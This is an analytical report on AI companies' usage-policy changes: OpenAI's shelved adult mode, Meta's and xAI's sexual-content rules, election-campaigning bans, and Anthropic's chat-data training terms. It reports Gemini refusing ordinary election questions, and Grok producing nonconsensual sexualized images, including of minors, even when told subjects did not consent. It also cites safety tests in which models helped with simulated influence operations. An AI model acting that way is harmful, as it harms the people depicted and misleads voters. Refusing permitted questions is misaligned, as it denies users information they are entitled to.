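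Investors questioned why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The planned feature was fairly modest, since it would have produced text but no pornographic images, audio or video. The potential harm to the company was much larger. By March, OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and it had just listed them among the main risks to its business in a document for investors. In one case, described in Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), the user had come to treat ChatGPT as a friend and confidante, according to the complaint. The scandal over sexualized images made with xAI's Grok, which Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* mentions as background, probably made the idea even less attractive.

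OpenAI was also cutting other projects. In the same week, it announced it would close Sora, its video generator, which used a lot of computing power relative to its revenue. According to The Next Web, investors preferred a "super app" that would combine ChatGPT with coding tools for businesses. The TechRadar opinion piece *'This was never just about sex'* argues that OpenAI was starting to behave like a company preparing to go public, though it had not announced plans to do so.

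The dates favor the commercial explanation. OpenAI kept working on the feature for about two months after its advisers unanimously opposed it in January. It shelved the plan after investors had turned against it, when the company was already dropping another costly consumer product. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* says that investor criticism and internal resistance together were reportedly decisive, while The Next Web suggests that investors may have mattered most. OpenAI has also not adopted any principle against erotica. It repeated its belief in treating adults like adults weeks before shelving the plan, and it has left itself free to revive it.

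But the objections on principle probably still mattered, because they were a large part of what made the product a bad investment. Investors would have worried much less about OpenAI's reputation if the advisers' and employees' warnings had seemed far-fetched. The lawsuits also turned alleged harm to users into a financial risk. But the lawsuits can't be the whole explanation, since the parents of a 16-year-old had already sued OpenAI in August 2025, before Altman made his promise. The objections seem to have worked mainly by making a product that was never going to earn much riskier, and they might well have failed against a more profitable one.

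### Why opponents had time to stop it

OpenAI deleted its military ban with immediate effect, and the public learned of it only afterward. Allowing erotica was much slower because OpenAI had to retrain its models and build a working age check. Altman had also announced the plan in advance. Advisers, employees and investors therefore had five months to object, and technical failures strengthened their arguments over time.

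When a company carries out a change, outsiders usually see only the reasons it published and perhaps a few leaked objections. With this failed plan, they can also see which objections the company overrode, which ones came shortly before it gave up, and how large an error rate it was struggling with. A list of only completed reversals would leave out cases like this one and make companies' plans to loosen their rules look harder to stop than they are.

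The surviving restriction is still weak. OpenAI can relax the erotica rule for adults through an instruction that users never see. In the Model Spec, OpenAI promises to be open about significant changes to its models' behavior, including those made through such instructions, so a revival would probably be public. But its published rules don't require it to finish the research before lifting the restriction.

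## Meta and xAI tighten sexual-content rules after public exposure

OpenAI shelved its adult mode before release, but Meta and xAI tightened their limits on sexual content only after outsiders exposed what their chatbots could already do. Meta's internal guidelines had let its chatbots hold romantic conversations with children. xAI had given users of X, the social network it owns, a tool that would undress people in photographs.

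### Meta's internal guidelines

In August 2025, Reuters reported on a Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. According to the report, which Global News carried, the document allowed the chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

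Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said it had removed the passages about children after Reuters sent questions earlier that month, so the change took about two weeks at most. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that Meta revised the guidelines only after the report made them public. Reuters is probably right about the order, since it knew when it had sent its questions. If so, Meta acted because it faced the prospect of publication, before the report appeared.

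Meta called the passages an error, but Markey pointed out that the document repeatedly used children in its examples, even though Meta says it bars children from its platforms. A single bad sentence could more easily have slipped through a review of 200 pages. The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025) linked the guidelines, which also permitted some racist content, to Meta's efforts to answer complaints about "woke AI". Meta had hired a right-wing activist for that purpose, but that doesn't show who wrote these rules or why.

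Meta tightened its rules, but this was not strictly a reversal because the company had never publicly said it allowed such conversations. Neither the old rule nor its removal would appear in an archive of published policies.

Senator Josh Hawley (2025), a Missouri Republican, demanded every draft and version of the standards by September 19. He also requested Meta's documents on how it kept chatbots from romantic exchanges with users under 18, and asked who had approved the rules and how long they had been in force. The duration matters here because a quick correction after exposure doesn't show how long the rule had applied.

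Later in 2025, Meta updated its chatbots to block conversations with teenagers about self-harm and romance, The Decoder reported. MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta extended parental supervision tools to its Meta AI app worldwide in October 2026. The tools let parents monitor and restrict what their teenagers do in the app, but they help only if parents use them.

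In August 2026, Meta reached a much larger agreement with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. Meta (2026) presented it as a continuation of its earlier work on teenagers' safety. Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough* put the settlement at $17 billion and reported that nearly every state attorney general was asking Congress for more protections two months later. The agreement gives Meta a reason to be careful with teenagers in general, but it can't explain the removal of the chatbot passages, which happened a year earlier.

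### How many images Grok made

xAI's permissiveness was public from the start. In 2025 it launched a "Spicy" mode for Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, which Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites as a sign that the company was deliberately pursuing edgier material. On December 29, X users gained a feature for editing images through Grok's public account. Anyone could ask the account to alter a photo of a real person, and it would post the result for everyone to see.

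Interest surged on December 31, when Elon Musk, who runs xAI, shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Many users were asking it to remove the clothes from images of women and children.

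Three groups estimated how much of this output was sexualized. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which studies online hate and disinformation, made the highest estimate. The earliest estimate, from January 5, is in AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

| Source | Images examined | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | Counted people in minimal clothing; an AI model judged ages | 53% showed minimal clothing, 81% of those on women; 2% of all images showed people who looked 18 or younger |
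| New York Times | 525,000 from January 1–7 | Two AI models, with reporters checking a selection | At least 41%, or 1.8 million sexualized images of women |
| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000 from December 29 to January 8 | Counted sexual poses, underwear, swimwear and similar content, then extrapolated | About 65%, or just over 3 million images of men, women and children |

The estimates are closer than they seem. AI Forensics' percentages imply that about 43 percent of images showed women in minimal clothing, which is close to the Times' figure. CCDH's estimate is higher partly because it included men and children. CCDH has also been in a legal dispute with Musk, who sued it in 2023 over its research on X. A court dismissed the suit, and his appeal was pending in January. But the Times used its own data and reached a total of the same order of magnitude.

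CCDH's estimate of more than 23,000 sexualized images of children is less precise because it rests on 101 images in the sample. Chance alone could move it by about a fifth in either direction. None of the three groups could establish consent from the images, and some people may have edited pictures of themselves. Even so, the scale far exceeded the 20,000 images that Davidson and colleagues cited. Conger and colleagues note that one of the largest earlier forums for fake sexual content hosted 43,000 videos at its peak.

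### How xAI and governments responded

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X a week after the editing feature appeared (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom and X then took their main steps within three weeks.

| Date | xAI and X | Governments and regulators |
|---|---|---|
| January 5 | | Ofcom gives X until January 9 to explain how it protects users; France has just opened an investigation |
| January 8 or 9 | Limit Grok's image creation on X to paying users | |
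| By January 12 | | Indonesia and Malaysia block access; Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| January 14 | Stop Grok's account from putting real people in revealing clothing, even for paying users | California opens an investigation |
| January 16 | | California orders xAI to stop making nonconsensual explicit images |
| January 26 | | The European Commission opens an investigation |

Sources disagree on some details. Conger and colleagues date the limit to paying users to January 8, while Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* gives January 9. Futurism wrote that Indonesia and Malaysia had banned X, but Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* (2026) says Malaysia's restriction applied to Grok, which fits later reports of its removal. The date of California's investigation comes from Common Sense Media's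 risk assessment of Grok (2026).

The European Commission had also ordered X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to Quartz. Thirty-five state attorneys general wrote to xAI asking how it would prevent such images.

X presented its January 14 announcement as consistent with its existing rules, saying that it would "continue to have zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and nonconsensual nudity. The written rules therefore changed little, but X tightened the product settings to stop one version of Grok from doing something that X already claimed not to tolerate.

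### Whether the new limits worked

Limiting access to paying users significantly reduced the number of images, Conger and colleagues found, but any subscriber could still undress strangers in images. Quartz reported that some non-paying users could still edit images on X, and Futurism noted that Grok's website still produced explicit images for free.

The January 14 block worked better on Grok's public account. The account mostly ignored requests for bikinis afterward, though it still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The block did not cover Grok's app or website, where people could still make such images in private. X was also slow to remove existing images. As of January 15, 29 of the 101 sexualized images of children that CCDH had found were still in public posts.

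Nine Reuters reporters ran the most careful test, described in The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. They gave Grok photos of themselves and one another fully clothed, and asked it to show the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. In many prompts, they said the person had not consented or was especially vulnerable.

Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests from Reuters reporters between January 14 and 16. In 17 of those cases, the reporters had told Grok they would use the images to degrade the person. After Reuters asked xAI for comment, the reporters tried again on January 27 and 28, and Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests. The rate fell from 82 to 67 percent, but a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything.

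ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same prompts, so it is hard to argue that xAI faced an unsolved technical problem. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, which may explain part of the difference.

### Press exposure and legal threat

The order of events at Meta separates the two causes fairly well. Meta removed the passages after a reporter's questions and before the senators' letters. Its lawyers must have seen that the passages could lead to lawsuits, so legal risk probably played some part, but no regulator had to threaten it. The later limits on teenagers came after both the article and Hawley's demand, so it is impossible to say which mattered more.

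The causes are much harder to separate for xAI, because press coverage and official action grew at the same time. The Associated Press was already reporting on international criticism on January 6 (Chan, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*), and by then Ofcom had set its deadline.

Still, several details suggest that the law influenced xAI more than the press did. The company repeatedly answered Reuters' questions about its tests with "Legacy Media Lies", but both X and xAI had replied to Ofcom by January 9. X limited image creation to paying users on January 8 or 9. It announced the full block two days after Ofcom opened its investigation and within days of two countries cutting off access to Grok.

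The design of the new limits also suggests that X was responding to the law. Besides blocking edits by Grok's account worldwide, X restricted the generation of such images where they are illegal, *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports. Bad publicity crosses borders, so a company worried only about its reputation would have had little reason to vary the restriction by location. The lack of limits on the separate app is more ambiguous. Ofcom could not investigate that service under Britain's Online Safety Act, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, but images made there were also less visible to journalists.

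xAI also had a commercial reason to resist. On January 6, X's head of product said that the site had just seen the highest engagement in its history, though he did not mention the images. Officials could threaten something that bad press apparently had not, which was to take away users or revenue. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, and a national block removes a whole market at once.

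Even so, press coverage probably led regulators to act sooner. Reporters and researchers documented the images, and Ofcom said it had opened its investigation after widespread reports.

### How quickly the companies acted

Both companies tightened their limits much faster than most companies in the military cases loosened theirs. This comparison depends on the starting points chosen, so the table measures each change from an outside event or a public launch that plausibly prompted it.

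| Change | Clock starts | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI adds surveillance limits to its Pentagon deal | Announcement of the deal | 3 |
| xAI limits Grok's images on X to paying users | Launch of the editing feature | 10 or 11 |
| Meta removes the passages on children | Reuters' questions | 14 at most |
| xAI blocks edits of real people on X | Launch of the editing feature | 16 |
| Google accepts "any lawful" military use | Pentagon demand to its AI contractors | 108 |
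| Google deletes its weapons and surveillance pledge | OpenAI's deletion of its military ban | 391 |

The first row is a tightening on a different subject, which suggests that public criticism may affect how quickly a company changes a rule more than sexual content does. A company facing criticism can delete a paragraph or switch off a feature in an afternoon, and each day it waits brings more bad news. A company that wants to loosen a rule usually faces no such pressure, so it may negotiate contracts or wait for a rival to go first.

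But the comparison exaggerates how slow loosenings are. Companies prepare them in private, so outsiders don't know when the work began, which is why OpenAI's deletion of its military ban isn't in the table. The times for Meta and xAI also start at public exposure, so they leave out the period before it, when Meta's guidelines were in force and xAI was offering its Spicy mode.

### Whether the tightenings have lasted

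Meta appears to have kept its new limits and added to them, as one would expect while attorneys general and Congress are paying attention. But the detailed standards were an internal document, and outsiders learned of the old passages through a leak. They might need another leak, or careful tests of the chatbots, to notice if Meta loosened the rules again.

xAI's record is worse. In June 2026, WIRED found that Grok was still hosting sexualized fake images of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). xAI removed the links that WIRED had found. This doesn't show that X withdrew the January block, which applied to edits by Grok's account on X. It does suggest that xAI was still removing images after reporters pointed them out instead of preventing them.

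Some governments have also eased their pressure. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok after X promised the new limits, although Reuters' tests showed that the chatbot would still produce a lot of sexual content. But California's attorney general said after those tests that its investigation was "still very much underway".

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in October, nine months after it began, and the regulator had not issued a provisional finding. It had narrowed the case to illegal content. During the investigation, it also found that some accounts without verified ages could see pornography on X, a flaw not directly related to the Grok reports. X fixed the flaw as soon as Ofcom raised it. This is good evidence that a regulator can get a quick change from X without a public scandal over the same problem, at least when the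 fix is easy.

The European Commission had not announced an outcome by December 3. Vergnolle argues that the case should be easy. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, yet none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One report classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She notes that the US government is pressing European regulators to enforce the law less strictly.

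A separate EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect the same week, so the restriction on such tools in the EU no longer depends on what xAI chooses to allow. Vergnolle questions whether a new ban was the right response when the Commission had not yet enforced its existing rules.

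## Rules on political campaigning at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI restricted political campaigning before anyone knew how much harm chatbots could do in an election. Both companies had bans by September 2023. *U.S. elections readiness* (Anthropic, 2024) noted that the 2024 US election cycle was the first with widely available generative AI. In early 2024, OpenAI wrote that it was "still working to understand how effective our tools might be for personalized persuasion" and that, until it knew more, it would not let people build applications for campaigning or lobbying. Anthropic later gave a similar reason for its ban, the "unknown risks" of AI-generated content.

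The rules cover five activities:

- Campaign writing argues for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, in anything from a speech to a fundraising email.
- Lobbying tries to influence officials' decisions on laws and regulations.
- Voter targeting uses data about people to decide who should get which message, or to tailor the message to each person.
- Impersonation passes content off as the work of a real candidate, official or news outlet.
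- Influence operations are coordinated efforts to sway opinion through fake personas, fabricated content or deceptive amplification.

Campaign writing and lobbying are ordinary parts of democratic politics, while impersonation and influence operations depend on deception. Voter targeting is harder to judge. A targeted message can be honest, but AI makes it easy to write a different one for every voter, so hardly anyone can see everything a campaign has promised.

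### Anthropic's ban widens, then narrows

Anthropic's first rule on campaigning applied only to businesses. In June 2024, five months before the US presidential election, the company extended it to all users and made it much broader. It has since narrowed the rule twice. The table compares Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) with three of the four versions that followed.

| In force from | Campaign writing and lobbying | Voter targeting |
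|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Businesses may not engage in "political advocacy or lobbying" | Businesses may not create "targeted campaigns to influence the outcome of elections or referendums" |
| June 2024 | Nobody may "promote or advocate for a particular political candidate, party, issue or position", or lobby officials | No separate clause, but the general ban covers it |
| September 2025 | Allowed unless deceptive or disruptive | Nobody may engage in "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data" |
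| November 2026 | Allowed unless deceptive or disruptive | No clause |

The June 2024 policy, read literally, barred people from using Claude to write a letter to the local council about a bike lane, since that promotes a position on an issue. Anthropic probably did not pursue such cases. That October, it said its enforcement included changing Claude's instructions, auditing how developers used the model and, "in some extreme cases", suspending accounts.

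Anthropic narrowed the ban in 2025, saying users had complained that it interfered with policy research, civic education and political writing. The new version let campaigns use Claude for speeches, leaflets and fundraising appeals, and let lobbyists use it to draft briefings for legislators. It still prohibited false claims in lobbying material and automated messages that hid their AI origin.

Anthropic also changed how it tested its models. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with 300 harmful requests, which Claude should decline, and 300 legitimate ones, which it should fulfill. The legitimate requests include "creating campaign content," and fulfilling some of those requests would have broken Anthropic's policy two years earlier. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8 percent of the time.

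### What changed in the 2026 revision

Anthropic published its next revision on October 8, 2026, effective November 12. Anthropic deleted the clause on personalized targeting and removed the words "or Engage in Targeted Campaign Activities" from the section's title. Because the title changed too, the deletion was probably deliberate.

Anthropic now allows two campaign uses of Claude that its 2025 policy prohibited. A campaign can give Claude a list of voters with their ages, party registration and voting history, and ask for a different appeal to each of them. It can also ask Claude which voters should hear about taxes and which about schools.

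Other clauses still restrict campaigns. The current policy bans automated calls or messages to voters at scale "that conceal their artificial origin", so a campaign that sends thousands of tailored emails may have to disclose that AI wrote them. It also bans targeting people without their consent by monitoring their "online activities, communications, or associations", including through data already collected. On a strict reading, that would rule out using many of the detailed profiles that data brokers sell. Anthropic probably wrote that clause with surveillance in mind, and it is unclear whether the company would apply it to an ordinary campaign.

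The revision also added a section called "Do Not Engage in Deceptive Campaigns or Artificial Activity", which covers commercial as well as political deception. It prohibits:

- running fake personas, accounts, media outlets or organizations to mislead people about who is speaking or how many people agree
- hiding who paid for content meant to influence the public or officials
- spreading content through a network of seemingly independent websites to conceal its common source
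- planting misleading content in the sources from which search engines and AI systems draw their answers
- building tools for such campaigns, or selling them as a service

Anthropic said that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. It acknowledged that its policy already prohibited this, in rules "scattered across" several sections, so much of the new section reorganizes existing rules. Rijo treats the ban on manipulating the sources that AI answers draw on as new, and it is more specific than anything in the earlier versions.

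Anthropic also made the policy easier to enforce. Rijo points out that the company used to act when it learned that a user had violated the policy, but can now act when it suspects a violation. That should help against influence operations, which are designed to be hard to prove. It also leaves a wrongly suspected campaign with fewer grounds for appeal.

Anthropic wrote of the elections section that it had refined its political restrictions in every version of the policy. It attributed its yearly updates in general to its models' growing capabilities and to customer feedback. Anthropic announced the new policy 26 days before the midterm elections of November 3, but the policy took effect nine days after them, so the ban on personalized targeting remained in force through election day. Shanklin (2026), in *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*, reported that Anthropic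 was "tightening its election policy ahead of the midterms". That fits the new section on deception, which was not yet in force on election day, but not the deletion of the targeting ban.

An annual schedule is enough to explain the timing, though Anthropic may have chosen the date to avoid changing the rules during an election. Anthropic gave a month's notice in 2025, and the same notice in 2026 would have put the start date after the midterms anyway.

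### OpenAI keeps its ban and defines it

OpenAI's ban is older than Anthropic's. Semafor's *OpenAI shut down DC company's pitch to apply ChatGPT to politics* traces it to a policy update in March 2023, although OpenAI's changelog has no entry for that month. The rule banned producing campaign materials in high volumes, aiming them at particular demographics, building campaign chatbots, and lobbying, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies*. It exempted "grassroots advocacy campaigns".

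By early 2024, OpenAI's policy banned "engaging in political campaigning or lobbying", including with materials "personalized to or targeted at specific demographics", as quoted in the Mozilla Foundation's *Open Source Research & Investigations*. OpenAI still prohibits both, but it now defines campaigning in a separate help article, *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure.

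| Campaign task | OpenAI's current rule |
|---|---|
| Drafting a speech or talking points that a person will deliver | Allowed |
| Brainstorming slogans | Allowed |
| Summarizing polls or analyzing campaign data for internal use | Allowed |
| Writing campaign emails, texts or posts at scale | Banned |
| Writing messages for individual voters or groups of voters | Banned, even if a person reviews them before they go out |
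| Deciding which voter should get which message | Banned |
| Running a campaign chatbot for the public | Banned |

The definition loosens the rule slightly, because the 2024 wording, read literally, prohibited using ChatGPT to draft a candidate's speech. OpenAI has otherwise kept its main prohibitions from 2023, so it has been stricter than Anthropic on voter targeting since November 12.

The definition leaves some cases unclear. A volunteer who asks ChatGPT for one Facebook post in support of a candidate doesn't seem to be producing messages at scale, yet the examples of prohibited content include "posts" and "comments". The article also doesn't define lobbying, so a charity that wants help with a letter to a senator has little guidance on whether that is allowed.

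OpenAI kept the ban through the 2026 midterms. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* said the company would continue to prohibit scaled campaign messaging and to keep political ads off its platform. The company also backed legislation on AI in elections, according to Campaigns & Elections' *OpenAI Outlines Election Safeguards Ahead of Midterms*. Parks (2026) reported in *OpenAI starts election 'war room' to monitor products during midterm races* that, in the final week, OpenAI set up a "war room" to watch for uses that broke its terms and for models acting on their own.

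### A ban that ChatGPT did not follow

In August 2023, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had not enforced its ban for months. ChatGPT wrote a message encouraging suburban women in their 40s to vote for Donald Trump, promising them "a safe environment for your family". For city dwellers in their 20s, it listed ten of Joe Biden's policies. Both examples come from a copy of the article, onlinezmeendotpk's *AI could be used in the 2024 election from disinformation to ads* (2023).

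OpenAI said in April 2023 that it was developing a classifier, a program that would flag requests for large volumes of campaign or lobbying text. In a test at least nine months later, the Mozilla Foundation used an ordinary paid ChatGPT account to produce personalized campaign ads in about five minutes.

In these tests, ChatGPT did not refuse requests that OpenAI's policy prohibited. The tests don't show whether a campaign could have produced thousands of such messages undetected, because a classifier built to detect large volumes would not have flagged a few test prompts. But the policy also banned targeted material, and nothing in the product enforced that part of the ban.

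OpenAI acted in at least two cases that had become public. In spring 2023, FiscalNote, a Washington, D.C., company, announced in a press release that it would use ChatGPT in the "multi-billion dollar lobbying and advocacy industry". Semafor reported that the line disappeared after OpenAI intervened. FiscalNote said it had never intended to break the rules.

In January 2024, OpenAI banned the developer of Dean.Bot, a chatbot promoting long-shot Democratic presidential candidate Dean Phillips. OpenAI said the developer was "knowingly violating" its rules on campaigning and impersonation. The bot went offline shortly after The Washington Post reported on its launch, according to an article reposted by 101feeds (2024).

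Both times, OpenAI enforced its rules after the violation was publicized. This is consistent with OpenAI relying on news reports to find violations, although it may also have taken many smaller actions that nobody reported. A campaign that used ChatGPT quietly in 2023 probably faced little risk of enforcement.

For that campaign, an unenforced ban in 2023 would have felt much like Anthropic's permission in 2026, but even an unenforced ban deters customers who follow their contracts. It also gives the company grounds to close an account, as happened to the developer of Dean.Bot. OpenAI could have started enforcing its rule at any time without telling anyone, whereas Anthropic would have to publish a new policy to bring back its targeting ban.

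It is hard to tell whether OpenAI's enforcement has improved. Thirty-nine congressional candidates reported paying for an OpenAI subscription in the 2026 election cycle, according to a Washington Post investigation summarized in Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026). The Post concluded that campaigns were using AI to court voters despite the companies' limits. The subscriptions alone are weak evidence of that, since OpenAI allows campaigns to use ChatGPT for speeches, research and office work.

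### Google limits the product instead

Google, by contrast, had no rule against using its models for campaigning, according to Klyman's April 2024 survey. But in December 2023 it had announced that its own chatbot, now called Gemini, would answer fewer questions about elections, and it extended this limit worldwide in 2024. The chatbot refused to answer questions about candidates and suggested trying Google Search.

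This limit needed no separate enforcement, because Gemini didn't answer. It was also crude, since it withheld basic facts from voters but didn't restrict developers who built campaign tools on Google's models. Gemini still declined many political questions in early 2025, months after the election that had prompted the limit. The limit's status at the 2026 midterms is uncertain.

### What drove the changes

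Customer demand is the best-documented reason for Anthropic's 2025 revision, because the company cited complaints from users and the new wording addressed them directly. It explains the 2026 revision less well, because policy research and civic education don't require targeting individual voters. Campaigns and their consultants are the obvious customers for targeting, but no public document shows that they asked Anthropic to allow it. OpenAI kept its ban, though its customers are just as likely to have wanted targeting.

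Ordinary political writing is also hard to police, which probably mattered as much in 2025. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week. In the United States, about 5.75 percent of conversations on its consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues. A ban on promoting any "issue or position" would require the company to decide which of these were advocacy and which were research, homework or argument for its own sake. OpenAI's emphasis on "scaled" messaging avoids much of this problem because volume is easier to detect than intent.

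A targeting ban is also hard to enforce, because a request for a letter to a retired nurse who worries about hospital closures could come from a campaign with a voter database or from the nurse's neighbor. But this difficulty alone doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped its ban. A company can at least look for repeated requests that contain voter records, and OpenAI evidently thinks the rule is worth keeping.

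Observed misuse clearly shaped the new section on deception. Anthropic cited cases it had found, and on the day it announced the revision, *OpenAI bans 'false front' influence operations in Russia and Iran* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported that OpenAI had shut down similar activity on ChatGPT. Anthropic also had reason to worry about what its models could do. In its spring tests, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately in 94 percent of simulated influence operations and Sonnet 4.6 in 90 percent, so a determined operator could still get some help. With the safeguards removed, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview could each complete more than half the tasks in an influence campaign on their own.

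Anthropic may also have loosened its rules because it found little misuse where it looked. Requests that broke its election rules made up about 0.002 percent of conversations in the October analysis, or at most about five in the whole sample. Targeting was still banned that week, so requests for it would have counted as violations and must have been rare. But this is weak evidence that targeting is harmless. A campaign would be more likely to connect its voter database to Claude through Anthropic's developer platform than to type requests into the consumer app, and some campaigns may have stayed away because of the ban.

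There is less evidence that political pressure over bias led to the 2025 change. Anthropic did not mention bias when it explained the change, and the ban had applied equally to every party. Still, Anthropic clearly worries about accusations of partisanship. It measures how evenly Claude treats opposing views before each launch, and it has asked outside groups, including the Foundation for American Innovation, to review how Claude handles political conversations. Removing the ban also reduces the risk of such accusations, because a broad ban on advocacy produces many refusals, and each refusal lets someone claim that Claude would have helped the other side.

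The revisions also fit an argument about election law. In *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, Gardner and Cleland (2026) note that 31 states have passed laws on election deepfakes, and argue that broad bans on a technology catch harmless uses and become outdated. Anthropic's policy now roughly follows this approach, since it prohibits deception but allows most honest persuasion. The argument is persuasive for campaign writing but less so for targeting, where the worry is that a campaign could tell each voter something true and still leave nobody able to check whether its promises are consistent.

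OpenAI has kept its ban on targeting, but its stated reason has changed. In 2024 it said the ban would last until it knew more about personalized persuasion. It now says its limits are meant to give the public, civil society and governments "more time to adapt to AI". OpenAI could research persuasion itself, but the new reason depends on its judgment of whether others have adapted. It has set no date or test for deciding either question, so it could decide before the 2028 presidential election that people have had enough time.

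## Chat data: longer retention, training by default and advertising

Rules on chat data cover whether a company trains new models on conversations, how long it keeps them, and whether it uses them to choose advertisements. These rules mainly limit the company, so loosening them affects everyone who uses a product, including people who would never ask it for erotica or campaign emails. Until 2025, Anthropic stood out among its competitors for not training on consumers' chats, as Heise's *Opt-out required* noted when the company changed that policy.

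### Anthropic starts training on consumer chats

In an earlier version of its *Privacy Policy*, Anthropic promised not to train its models on what people typed or on Claude's replies, except for conversations flagged for safety review, material that users reported to it, and conversations from users who had "explicitly opted in". In July 2025, the company was still repeating the promise for both free and paid plans in a help article, *I would like to input sensitive data into free Claude.ai*.

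On August 28, 2025, Anthropic announced new terms in Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*.

| | Old terms | New terms, training allowed | New terms, training refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ordinary chats | Only if the user opted in | Yes, for new and resumed chats | No |
| Training on flagged or reported chats | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stated retention period | 30 days | Five years | 30 days |

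The terms covered the Free plan and the paid individual plans, Pro and Max, including programming sessions in Claude Code. Anthropic exempted business, government and education customers, and developers who connect their own software to Claude.

Existing users saw a pop-up with a large black "Accept" button and, below it, a much smaller switch for training that was already turned on. The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* criticized this as manipulative. (A dark pattern is a design that steers people toward a choice they might not otherwise make.) Users could also click "Not now", but to keep using Claude they had to choose by the deadline, according to *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*, a notice from India's institute of chartered accountants (ICAI). New users made the choice when they signed up.

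Anthropic said it was "giving users the choice", while the new privacy policy, as quoted by the monitoring service ConductAtlas, allowed training "unless you opt out". Both descriptions are partly right. Existing users who never answered were not treated as consenting and would eventually lose access, but anyone who clicked the obvious button without reading had agreed to training. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) classified the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out, which fairly summarizes its practical effect.

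Anthropic later moved the deadline from September 28 to October 8 but left the preset switch as it was. Its changelog, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, lists the new date as one of "two minor updates" and gives no reason for the change. (Wheeler's entry, written the day after the announcement, gives September 25 as the date the terms take effect.)

Stanford Report's *Study exposes privacy risks of AI chatbot conversations* unfairly called this a "quiet change". Anthropic published a post, emailed users and showed them a pop-up before the new terms applied. By contrast, the public learned that OpenAI had deleted its military ban only after it had done so. The better criticism is of how Anthropic asked the question.

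### One conversation under the old and new rules

Suppose a user on the free plan told Claude about a medical diagnosis in May 2025 and left the chat in their history. Under the old terms, Anthropic could not train on the chat unless one of the three exceptions applied. If the user deleted the chat, it would disappear from their history at once and from Anthropic's storage within 30 days of the deletion. A chat the user didn't delete could stay on Anthropic's systems much longer.

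In September, the user clicks "Accept" and leaves the switch on. The May chat stays out of training unless they reopen it. If they do so in October to ask about a drug's side effects, it becomes a resumed chat. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), the data the company may use includes "the entire related conversation", so one new question apparently makes the diagnosis from May available for training too.

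Anthropic may then keep the chat in its training systems for up to five years in a "de-identified" form, according to its page *How long do you store my data?*. De-identification should remove obvious identifiers such as names, but it may not make a medical conversation anonymous. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) warns that the remaining details can still point to a particular person.

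If the user turns the switch off in December, Anthropic will leave both old and new chats out of future training. Deleting the chat also keeps it out of future training. Neither step removes it from a training run already in progress or from a finished model. Anthropic doesn't explain how it finds the de-identified copy of a deleted chat.

Whether the switch is on or off, if Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as violating its usage policy, it may keep the chat for up to two years and the scores from its safety filters for up to seven. It may also train on the chat. The old policy already allowed training on flagged chats for safety filters and "internal generative models", and the new one also mentions advancing "AI safety research". A user can instead discuss the diagnosis in an incognito chat, which Anthropic doesn't train on even when the switch is on.

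When a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic can store the whole conversation for up to five years. In July 2024 the limit was longer, and the company kept for ten years both feedback and other data that users had agreed to share, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store personal data*. Anthropic therefore already had a long retention period for volunteered data before the 2025 change, which applied one to everyone who left the default setting unchanged.

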